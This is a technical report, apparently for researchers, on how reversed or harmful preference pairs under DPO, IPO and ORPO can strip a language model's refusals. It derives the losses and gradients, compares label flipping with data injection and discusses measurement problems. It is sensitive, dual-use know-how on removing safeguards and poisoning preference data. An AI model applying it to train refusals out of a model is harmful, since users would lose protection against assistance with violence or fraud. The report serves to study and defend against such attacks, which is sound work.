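# Reversed and harmful preference pairs: how preference optimization can remove a model's safety training

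## How preference pairs teach a model to refuse

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled as better (the chosen answer) and one labeled as worse (the rejected answer). Training shifts the model toward the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers use preference pairs to make chat models clearer and more helpful, and to teach them to decline requests for help with violence, fraud and other harm. The same methods can train these refusals away if someone swaps the labels on the refusal pairs or writes new pairs in which a harmful answer is preferred to a refusal.

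### From text predictor to chat model

A language model starts out as a pretrained or "base" model, a neural network trained only to predict the next fragment of text, using a very large body of writing. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions. It also reproduces the misinformation and toxicity in its data, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Chat behaviour comes from a later phase, post-training. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The model first imitated demonstrations of good answers, then people compared its outputs, and reinforcement learning used those comparisons as a reward signal. Newer recipes keep much the same order. The openly documented OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models go through imitation, then preference pairs, then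 reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks, usually with a short reason or a safer suggestion. The model generates refusals the same way it generates other text, and its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights (the network's learned numbers) as the rest of its behavior. Many deployed products also add separate filters around the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes one, a classifier that checks prompts and answers and that cut violations by 65% on average across Meta's tests. But a person who runs a private copy of a model can leave the filter off, so that only the trained refusals remain.

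Meta trained those refusals first by imitation and then with what it calls "Safety DPO". The preference data included adversarial prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful responses, and borderline prompts, which resemble them but should get a helpful answer. Meta included the borderline prompts because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. It therefore tracked both the violation rate and the false refusal rate.

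In a typical safety pair, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected answer complies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, took both answers from the model itself, and used a harmful prompt only if the model had produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer to it. Training on these pairs therefore changed the balance between two behaviours the model already had, rather than teaching it a new one.

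The marks also show only which of the two answers is preferred, and training picks up whatever differs between them, intended or not. OLMo 3's preference data includes 125,000 pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen answers and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user to please) more than doubled over the preference stage. Preference training can also unintentionally weaken refusals, as it did in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), where small models trained on a general-purpose preference dataset lost some of the refusals they had learned by imitation. How much they lost depended on the text they had seen at the very end of pretraining.

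### The DPO loss

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward without letting the language model drift too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the same goal as RLHF in three steps.

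They began with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Next they took the known best solution to the RLHF problem: multiply each answer's original probability by an exponential factor that grows with its reward, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, that solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Nobody can practically compute the extra term, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is identical for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

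$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]
$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") answer. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the pairs.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
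- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. It is usually the model as it stood after imitation training.
- $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number inherited from RLHF, where a larger value means a heavier penalty for moving away from the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1. Here that value is the modelled probability that the chosen answer wins.

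Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r(y)$, which equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the implicit reward of answer $y$. It is zero when the trained model assigns an answer the same probability as the reference model does, positive when training has made the answer more probable, and negative when training has made it less probable. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

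For example, suppose the chosen answer is a refusal, the rejected one is a harmful reply, and beta is 0.5. Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so the margin is 0, the sigmoid gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the refusal four times as probable as before and the harmful reply a quarter as probable, the implicit rewards become about +0.69 and −0.69, the margin is 1.39, the sigmoid gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

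Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. It pushes harder on pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order, and hardly at all on pairs already ranked correctly by a large margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a reply's probability, so a harmful reply that has become four times as probable may still be very unlikely to appear. The loss also has no term for what the answers contain. Harmfulness affects training only through the labels that mark which answer is preferred, so if someone swaps them, the same procedure trains the model against refusing.

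### SFT, ORPO and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers by raising the probability of each successive piece of text in them. It doesn't use rejected answers, so nothing in the training directly lowers their probability. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen answers from a preference dataset, and the probability of the rejected answers rose as well.

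Their alternative, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty when the rejected answer's odds are high compared with the chosen answer's. The odds are $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the answer's length-adjusted probability. ORPO needs no reference model, and its SFT loss directly trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, which DPO's loss does not do.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which weights training changes. It doesn't depend on the loss, so it can be used with SFT or a preference method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original model and trained only pairs of thin matrices added alongside some of its large ones. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and memory use to a third. Papers sometimes list LoRA as an alternative to SFT and preference methods. *The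 Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested six ways of removing and restoring safety training, uses "LoRA" to mean SFT done with LoRA.

### How researchers measure lost safety

The usual test gives the model a list of harmful requests before and after training and measures two rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that a judge says it fulfilled. The two need not add up to 100%, since a model can also dodge the question or produce nonsense. The term "attack success rate" comes from research on jailbreaks, where the attack is a cleverly worded prompt. If someone has trained away the model's refusals, the requests can be plain, because the attack took place during training.

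A person or a program has to judge the model's answers. Matching stock refusal phrases is easy but inaccurate. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector of this kind labelled under 1% of answers unsafe, missing most of the unsafe ones and most of the softly worded refusals. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues put 1,900 harmful questions to each model, took a majority vote of three automatic judges, and report 0.84 agreement with human labels on a sample. Their "unsafety score" is the same measure as an attack success rate.

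The evidence on how far to trust such judges is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. However, the humans labelled only answers that a separate automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the easy cases. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another on a balanced sample of 80 examples. Agreement among judges also depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same answers. Their verdicts were fairly close on violence and similar topics. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe on the ground that a model should not give such advice at all,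 while the other judges did not do the same.

Even a decent judge distorts the number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as

$$
\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha),
$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. In their example two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It errs in different directions on the two, however, and reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Their paper deals with prompting attacks and leaves fine-tuning aside, but the arithmetic carries over, and there is an obvious way for the trouble to arise: fine-tuning can change the length and tone of a model's answers, and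 the judge's mistakes may change with them.

Studies also differ in their test prompts and in how they count successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on adult dating apps among 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had used in an earlier comparison. They also calculated that if testers draw 392 answers to each prompt and count a success when any one is harmful, a request that the model fulfils once in a hundred tries will succeed 98% of the time. Some studies do not measure refusal. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic toxicity score for the text GPT-2 wrote after provocative openings, and DPO lowered that score from 0.453 to 0.208. That is a real reduction, but it cannot be compared directly with an attack success rate.

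For these reasons, it is almost meaningless to rank a score of 70% in one paper against 85% in another. Large changes within a single study are much safer to interpret. Suppose a mediocre judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful answers rose from 5% to 90%, the measured share would rise from 33% to 84%, which is inaccurate but still clearly a large increase.

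### Who is in a position to alter the training

Reports of "removed safety training" cover three quite different situations, and evidence from one does not automatically hold in another.

In the simplest case, someone has the model's weights, usually because the developer released them for download. That person chooses the data, the loss and the length of training, can retry as often as necessary, and needs nobody's permission. Most of the experiments on removing refusals, including those of Zhang and colleagues, use this setting. The person can also pass the modified copy to others. Zhang and colleagues consider a company that adopts a third party's model without knowing its history and has to retrain it for safety before use.

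A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has less freedom than someone who has downloaded the weights. The customer supplies examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights on its own machines. The provider also chooses which training methods to offer, and can inspect the data, test the resulting model and run filters around it. An attack that succeeds on downloaded weights shows that the model is vulnerable to such data, but not that a hosted service would let the data reach training.

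In the remaining case, the attacker has no access to the model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that each stage of post-training draws on data from potentially untrusted sources, and someone who can reach one of those sources may be able to alter part of a developer's preference data. The developer still picks the loss and does the training, and the altered pairs are mixed in with honest ones, so the effect depends heavily on what share of the labels the attacker can change. But this tampering could affect more people than fine-tuning a private copy would, because the developer ships the resulting model to everyone.

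## What swapping the two answers does to the training objective

A reversed pair has the same prompt and answers as a safety pair, but the labels are swapped, so the refusal is now the rejected answer. DPO uses the labels only to decide which answer's implicit reward to subtract from the other's, so swapping them only changes the sign of the margin. This sign change determines what happens to the loss, the gradient and, in an idealized case, the model's refusal rate.

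### The reversed loss is the ordinary loss plus the margin

Let $y_w$ be the refusal and $y_l$ the harmful answer, and keep those names even after someone exchanges the labels. The margin $z$ of the correctly labeled pair is then the refusal's implicit reward minus the harmful answer's. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$. After the swap the two rewards trade places, the margin becomes $-z$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^{z})$. Subtracting one from the other gives

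$$
\log(1+e^{z}) - \log(1+e^{-z}) = \log\frac{e^{z}\,(e^{-z}+1)}{1+e^{-z}} = z .
$$

If the margin is 4, for instance, the ordinary loss is 0.018 and the reversed loss is 4.018.

The identity is older than DPO. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, studied classifiers that learn from unreliable labels, and they gave the name "linear-odd" to any loss for which $\ell(z)-\ell(-z)$ is a straight line through zero. Such a loss splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that is linear in $z$. For DPO the split looks like this:

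$$
\text{ordinary loss} = E(z) - \tfrac{z}{2}, \qquad \text{reversed loss} = E(z) + \tfrac{z}{2}, \qquad E(z) = \tfrac12\left[\log(1+e^{z}) + \log(1+e^{-z})\right].
$$

The shared part, $E(z)$, is lowest at $z=0$, where the trained model has the same relative preference between the two answers as the reference model, so it keeps the model near the reference under either labeling. Only the term $z/2$ determines which answer training favors, and the swap changes its sign.

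### The gradients

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ by small steps against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of $\log(1+e^{-z})$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the derivative of $\log(1+e^{z})$ is $\sigma(z)$. By the chain rule,

$$
\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{ordinary}} = -\sigma(-z)\,\nabla_\theta z, \qquad
\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{reversed}} = \sigma(z)\,\nabla_\theta z,
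$$

$$
\text{where}\quad \nabla_\theta z = \beta\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right].
$$

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta z$. The gradients for ordinary and reversed pairs lie along the same line, but an ordinary pair pushes the margin up with weight $\sigma(-z)$, while a reversed pair pushes it down with weight $\sigma(z)$.

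| Margin $z$ | Ordinary loss | Reversed loss | Weight of the ordinary pair | Weight of the reversed pair | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 55 |

A run that uses its own starting model as the reference always begins in the first row, where both weights are one half. So if two runs start from the same model, one with correct labels and the other with those labels reversed, their first steps are equal in size and opposite in direction, assuming plain gradient descent with the same step size.

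At a margin of 4, the correct pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient because the model has already learned it, while a reversed copy contributes nearly the maximum. The ratio of the two weights is $e^{z}$, and $e^4$ is about 55. Rafailov and colleagues built this weighting into DPO so that training would concentrate on the pairs the model ranks wrongly, but nothing in the loss distinguishes those pairs from pairs that someone has labeled wrongly.

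The factor of 55 applies only when the reference model is the one from before safety training. If someone downloads a finished chat model and uses it as the new reference, every margin resets to zero, so the reversed pairs start at a weight of one half.

The two weights always add up to 1, so the gradients differ by exactly $\nabla_\theta z$. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this for any model whose probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters. They also show that $\nabla_\theta z$ stays constant throughout training in log-linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In those models, each swapped label changes the gradient by a fixed vector that an attacker could calculate in advance. In a neural network, the vector changes as the parameters change, so two runs with opposite labels start in opposite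 directions but are not guaranteed to continue that way.

### An ideal case

The exact solution to the RLHF problem, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, shows where training would end if it fitted the preferences perfectly. Suppose the model can respond to a harmful prompt in only two ways, with one particular refusal or one particular harmful answer. In terms of odds, the solution is

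$$
\frac{\pi(\text{refuse})}{\pi(\text{comply})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{comply})}\cdot e^{\Delta r/\beta},
$$

where $\Delta r$ is the refusal's reward minus the harmful answer's.

Suppose a reference model refuses 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and $\Delta r/\beta$ is 4. Training multiplies the odds by $e^4$, or 54.6, raising them from 0.11 to 6.07, so the model now refuses about 86% of the time. If someone then makes this aligned model the reference and trains on the reversed preference, with a gap of the same size, the odds shrink by the same factor and the refusal rate returns to exactly 10%.

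DPO keeps no record of the model's earlier behavior, so the refusal rate returns to exactly 10% only because of two choices in this example. First, the aligned model is the reference. If the original model remained the reference, the optimum under reversed preferences would be a refusal rate of 0.2%, whichever weights training started from. Second, the reversed gap is the same size as the original one, which the method does not require. A reversed gap of 6 would lower the aligned model's refusal rate to 1.5%.

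### Where the symmetry fails

Real preference data rarely imply a reward gap of 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a finite gap means that people sometimes prefer the other answer. With beta equal to 1, a gap of 4 means that they choose the refusal in 98.2% of comparisons and the harmful answer in 1.8%. But a safety dataset may contain only one comparison for a given prompt, in which the refusal wins. Because the refusal has then won every comparison for that prompt, the gap that best fits the data is infinite.

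*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always wins, DPO's optimum gives the loser a probability of zero, however large beta is, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains the solution. Small samples are often unanimous even when opinion is divided. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time, five comparisons will all favor it about a third of the time. In a toy experiment with three possible actions and three consistent comparisons among them, DPO drove the top-ranked action's probability to 1 at every regularization strength tested. For reversed pairs, the same reasoning implies that the optimal model never refuses, instead of refusing 10% of the time as in the ideal case.

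In practice, training stops well before such an optimum, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one ordinary restraint on overfitting. The final refusal rate therefore depends on when training stops. In the example above, with beta at 1, a reversed run that ends when its own margin has reached 2 leaves the model refusing 45% of the time, and one that ends at 4 leaves it refusing 10% of the time. Progress slows because the weight on each reversed pair falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Formal guarantees in this area also assume limited training. Yang, Xu and Lai's follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), bounds the damage from swapped labels provided the trained model's weights stay within a fixed distance of the reference model's. A released chat model has also usually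 learned to refuse through imitation and reinforcement learning as well as preference pairs, so reversing the pairs does not reverse all the training that produced the refusals.

The algebra predicts a real model's behavior least well for answers that appear in no pair. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, not on their sum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and data on only two of them. Infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well, because the third answer can take any share of the probability. If training calls for a ratio of 6 to 1, probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30% satisfy it, and so do 6%, 1% and 93%. Each pair covers only two of a language model's astronomical number of possible answers, which include thousands of differently worded refusals.

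*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that this freedom matters in training. The chosen and the rejected answer can both lose probability while the loss improves, and whatever they lose must go to answers outside the pair, which can be refusals or compliant answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) lists unsafe prompts that the model complied with after DPO, even though both answers in the pair were refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports the opposite problem in a small Brazilian Portuguese model that DPO was supposed to teach to refuse. In one attempt, the model ranked practically every training pair correctly, yet the answers it wrote freely did not change, even on prompts from the training set. The paper attributes this failure to a small dataset and a strong existing tendency to comply. Likewise, a large margin on reversed pairs is not evidence that a model has stopped refusing, which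 only its freely written answers can show.

### An experiment with normal and swapped labels

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two labelings directly, although it studied a fondness for animals rather than refusals. The experiment tested whether a biased judge could pass its bias to another model purely by choosing between answers unrelated to the bias.

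The researchers used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. One copy, the student, had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each list of numbers it was given. The other copy, the judge, was told that it loved a certain animal (cats, lions or pandas). The researchers measured how much more probable each continuation was for the judge under these instructions than under neutral ones. They labeled the continuation with the biggest increase as the chosen answer and the one with the smallest as the rejected answer. Every text in the dataset was a list of numbers written by a neutral model, so the bias could enter only through the selection and labeling.

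They then trained one student on these pairs, a second on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a third, the control, on pairs selected by a judge with neutral instructions. After DPO, they asked each student 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favorite animal.

| Judge's animal | Change in preference score against control, normal labels | Change in preference score against control, swapped labels | Questions on which the student favored the animal more than the control did, normal labels | The same, swapped labels |
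|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 44% | 28% |

Swapping the labels reversed the direction of the effect on the preference score for all three animals, but not always with the same strength. The swapped labels had 1.4 times the effect of the normal ones for cats and 0.4 times for lions. The panda effect was tiny in both directions, and on the question-by-question count the normal labels did not beat the control. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate the chosen answers and then applied DPO, normal labels raised the panda score by 4.47, while swapped labels changed it by only −0.01.

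Some of this unevenness is expected. Two runs from the same starting point should, by the algebra, take equal and opposite first steps, but these figures come from finished runs and measure the distance to a control model that had also had preference training. The pairs also contained no animals, so they did not cover the measured behavior at all.

Two further results make the reversal look fragile. In a second round, with new continuations from the already trained students, the gap between the normal and swapped DPO models shrank for every animal. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more ordinary kind of judge, which read two continuations and named the one it preferred. With that judge, the cat result was the opposite of what a reversal predicts, because on at most 2% of questions did the student with normal labels favor cats more than the student with swapped labels did. The study therefore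 supports the claim that a swap can reverse what preference labels teach, though the extent varies a good deal. It doesn't show how much a swap would change refusals, where the pairs themselves spell out the behavior.

### Reversed pairs and harmful pairs

Papers on removing safety training often treat reversed pairs and harmful pairs as interchangeable. Reversed pairs are existing safety pairs with their labels swapped. Harmful pairs are made by writing or collecting a harmful answer and marking it as better than a refusal or a safer reply. The DPO loss has the same form for both, and if the texts are identical, the training is too.

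Reversed pairs and harmful pairs differ in where the text comes from. The harmful answer in a reversed pair was originally an example of what to avoid. It may be vague, mild or factually wrong, because whoever built the safety dataset had no reason to make it useful. A person who writes harmful pairs can choose the topic, level of detail and style, and can cover subjects missing from the developer's safety data.

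Reversed and harmful pairs also relate differently to the model's earlier training. If the model trained on the original safety pair, the reversed pair opposes what that pair taught, and the identity above relates the two losses. A harmful pair may have no counterpart in the earlier training. In that case, we can still write its loss with the labels swapped, but the model never trained on the swapped pair, so there is no earlier shift in the odds for the harmful pair to cancel.

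The distinction also affects what an attacker can do. Yang and colleagues separate label flips from data injection. Flipping labels keeps the dataset the same size, and the attacker can only choose which existing comparisons to flip. With injection, the attacker adds new comparisons. Someone who controls only the labeling can produce reversed pairs but no new text, while someone who trains a private copy of a model can use either method. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues took 100 published unsafe question-and-answer examples and generated a safe response to each question as the rejected answer. In this report's terms, those are harmful pairs, so the results give little evidence about what reversing a developer's own safety data would do.

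### Swaps under IPO and ORPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed an alternative to DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO), to deal with the infinite gap that one-sided labels produce. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. In terms of the same margin $z$, the loss on one pair is

$$
\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(z - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad
\ell_{\mathrm{IPO,\,reversed}} = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(z + \tfrac12\right)^2 .
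$$

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this squared loss sets the same target margin of one half for every pair. Swapping the answers moves the target from $+\tfrac12$ to $-\tfrac12$. As with the logistic loss, the losses for the two orderings differ by an amount linear in the margin, here $2z/\beta^2$ (Patrini and colleagues list both losses as having this property), and their gradients at $z=0$ are equal and opposite.

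Away from zero, DPO keeps pushing the margin up, ever more weakly, however large it grows, while IPO stops at the target and pushes the margin back down if training overshoots. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty for leaving the reference model, while the preferences that IPO optimizes are bounded.

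In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' simplest example, a reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and one of them is always preferred. DPO's optimal policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 100% at any beta. IPO's gives it 62% when beta is 1 and 99.3% when beta is 0.1. If the labels are swapped, IPO gives that same answer 38% and 0.7%, respectively.

This bounded target restores the symmetry of the ideal case. With beta at one eighth, IPO shifts the log-odds by exactly 4, so the model that refuses 10% of the time rises to 86%. A reversed run from there returns it to 10%, even though all the labels within each run agree. IPO offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, who usually chooses beta as well as the labels and can get a larger shift with a smaller beta. The guarantee also covers only the relative probability of the two answers in the pair. Gheshlaghi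 Azar and colleagues tested IPO on toy problems with three or four actions and left tests on language models to future work.

ORPO changes in a way that has no parallel in DPO or IPO. Hong and colleagues combine two terms. For a correctly labeled pair,

$$
\ell_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma(u), \qquad
u = \log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l \mid x)},
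$$

where $P$ is the length-adjusted probability and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the comparison. After a swap the loss increases by

$$
\lambda u + \log\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P(y_l \mid x)} .
$$

The first part is the familiar identity, with $u$ in place of the margin. The second part comes from the imitation term, which trains the model to reproduce the refusal token by token before the swap and the harmful answer after it. Swapping the answers does not reverse this term's effect, because the swapped term raises the probability of the harmful answer but does not directly lower the probability of the refusal.

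ORPO also has no reference model, so the comparison starts from the model's actual odds rather than from zero. Suppose an aligned model gives the refusal a length-adjusted probability $P$ of 0.8 and the harmful answer 0.4. The odds are 4 and 0.67, a ratio of 6, and the weight on the comparison is 0.14 with correct labels and 0.86 with swapped ones. The gradient also divides each answer's push by $1-P$, which, with swapped labels, multiplies the downward push on the refusal by 5 and the upward push on the harmful answer by 1.7. Hong and colleagues describe this factor as amplifying improbable answers, but their formula amplifies probable ones. With swapped labels, the comparison term therefore mainly pushes down the refusal, while the imitation term trains the model to write the harmful answer.

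DPO has no imitation term, so it can lower its loss on a reversed pair by making the refusal less probable, without making the harmful answer likely. In Zhang and colleagues' test with the 100 harmful pairs, ORPO removed the most safety and DPO had only a slight effect. That ranking fits the difference between the losses, but the test did not isolate the imitation term as the cause.

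## Suppressing refusals versus teaching harmful answers

The loss on a reversed pair can fall because the harmful answer becomes more probable or because the refusal becomes less probable. In the first case the model may start giving harmful help, while in the second it may only stop apologizing and write something else. With beta at 0.5, for instance, these three outcomes have equal margins and equal losses:

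| Chosen answer's probability | Rejected answer's probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as high as before | A quarter of what it was | 1.39 |
| Unchanged | A sixteenth of what it was | 1.39 |
| A quarter of what it was | A sixty-fourth of what it was | 1.39 |

In the last row, both answers have lost probability. This happens often enough in practice that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it.

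### Why the rejected answer often moves further

*Rethinking DPO* offers a simple explanation. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. The chosen answer's probability can grow by at most a factor of 2.5, to 100%, but the rejected answer's can shrink by any factor. Halving the rejected answer's probability lowers it by only 5 percentage points, yet improves the ratio of chosen to rejected as much as doubling the chosen answer's probability, which would raise it by 40 points. Once the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, the loss is near its minimum almost regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

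The researchers then trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a general preference dataset. The preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, the rejected one more sharply. Making so many passes over so little data is an extreme test, but it shows the effect of minimizing the loss function for long enough.

The ceiling matters less for answers of realistic length, because any particular 200-word reply has a minute probability that could rise a long way. DPO also pushes equally hard on the log probabilities of the two answers. For long answers, the imbalance therefore has to come from the weights that all answers share and from the requirement that their probabilities sum to one.

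### Where the freed probability goes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. At the first token where the chosen and rejected answers differ, a DPO step directly raises the chosen token's score and lowers the rejected token's. After that, the two answers continue separately, so later positions in the rejected answer have no chosen token to raise. Lowering the rejected token's probability at one of these positions raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

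The table shows one such step, with four possible tokens and a step size of 1.

| Token | Before | After a push against token D | After a push against token A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down token D, which had only one percentage point to lose, raised A by ten points, mostly at the expense of B and C. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why DPO works better when the model itself wrote the rejected answers, since the model is less likely to give those answers a low probability. When the rejected token is the most probable one, as in the last column, all the other tokens gain.

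The "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" are easier to follow as separate ideas, though some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treat them as two names for one thing. Squeezing concerns where probability goes, while likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability even as its margin over the rejected answer grows. Probability can also flow to a third answer without displacement. In one experiment from *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer gained probability and the rejected one lost it, as intended, but an answer that had been likely from the start also gained.

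### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* named likelihood displacement and gave the most detailed account of its causes. The paper calls displacement benign if the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

The researchers first reduced the problem to one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After a short round of imitation training, they used DPO to teach the model to prefer one word to another. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

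| Model | Preference taught | Chosen word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% to 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | Variants of "no" and of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

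When the two words were close in meaning, some probability went to words with the opposite meaning. This shift seems less permanent in the paper's step-by-step results than in the summary. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points after five training steps, but by step 25 the largest gains were for forms of "no" with different spacing or capitalization.

The theory explains both kinds of shift with vectors. The model summarizes the text so far as a hidden embedding, and each token has a vector of its own, its unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. For a pair of one-word answers, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The score of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

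$$
\langle W_z,\; W_{w} - W_{l} \rangle ,
$$

where $W_w$, $W_l$ and $W_z$ are the vectors of the chosen word, the rejected word and the other token.

If each vector is just a number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, then the direction from "Never" to "No" is +1. A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. Training the model away from "Never" therefore moves it past "No" and toward "Yes".

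Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training also adjusts the word vectors, which favors the chosen word. But in every case the researchers measured, the difference between the two words' vectors still had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen word's vector than along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular component was 3.14 and the parallel component was 0.16.

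### A measure of similarity between answers

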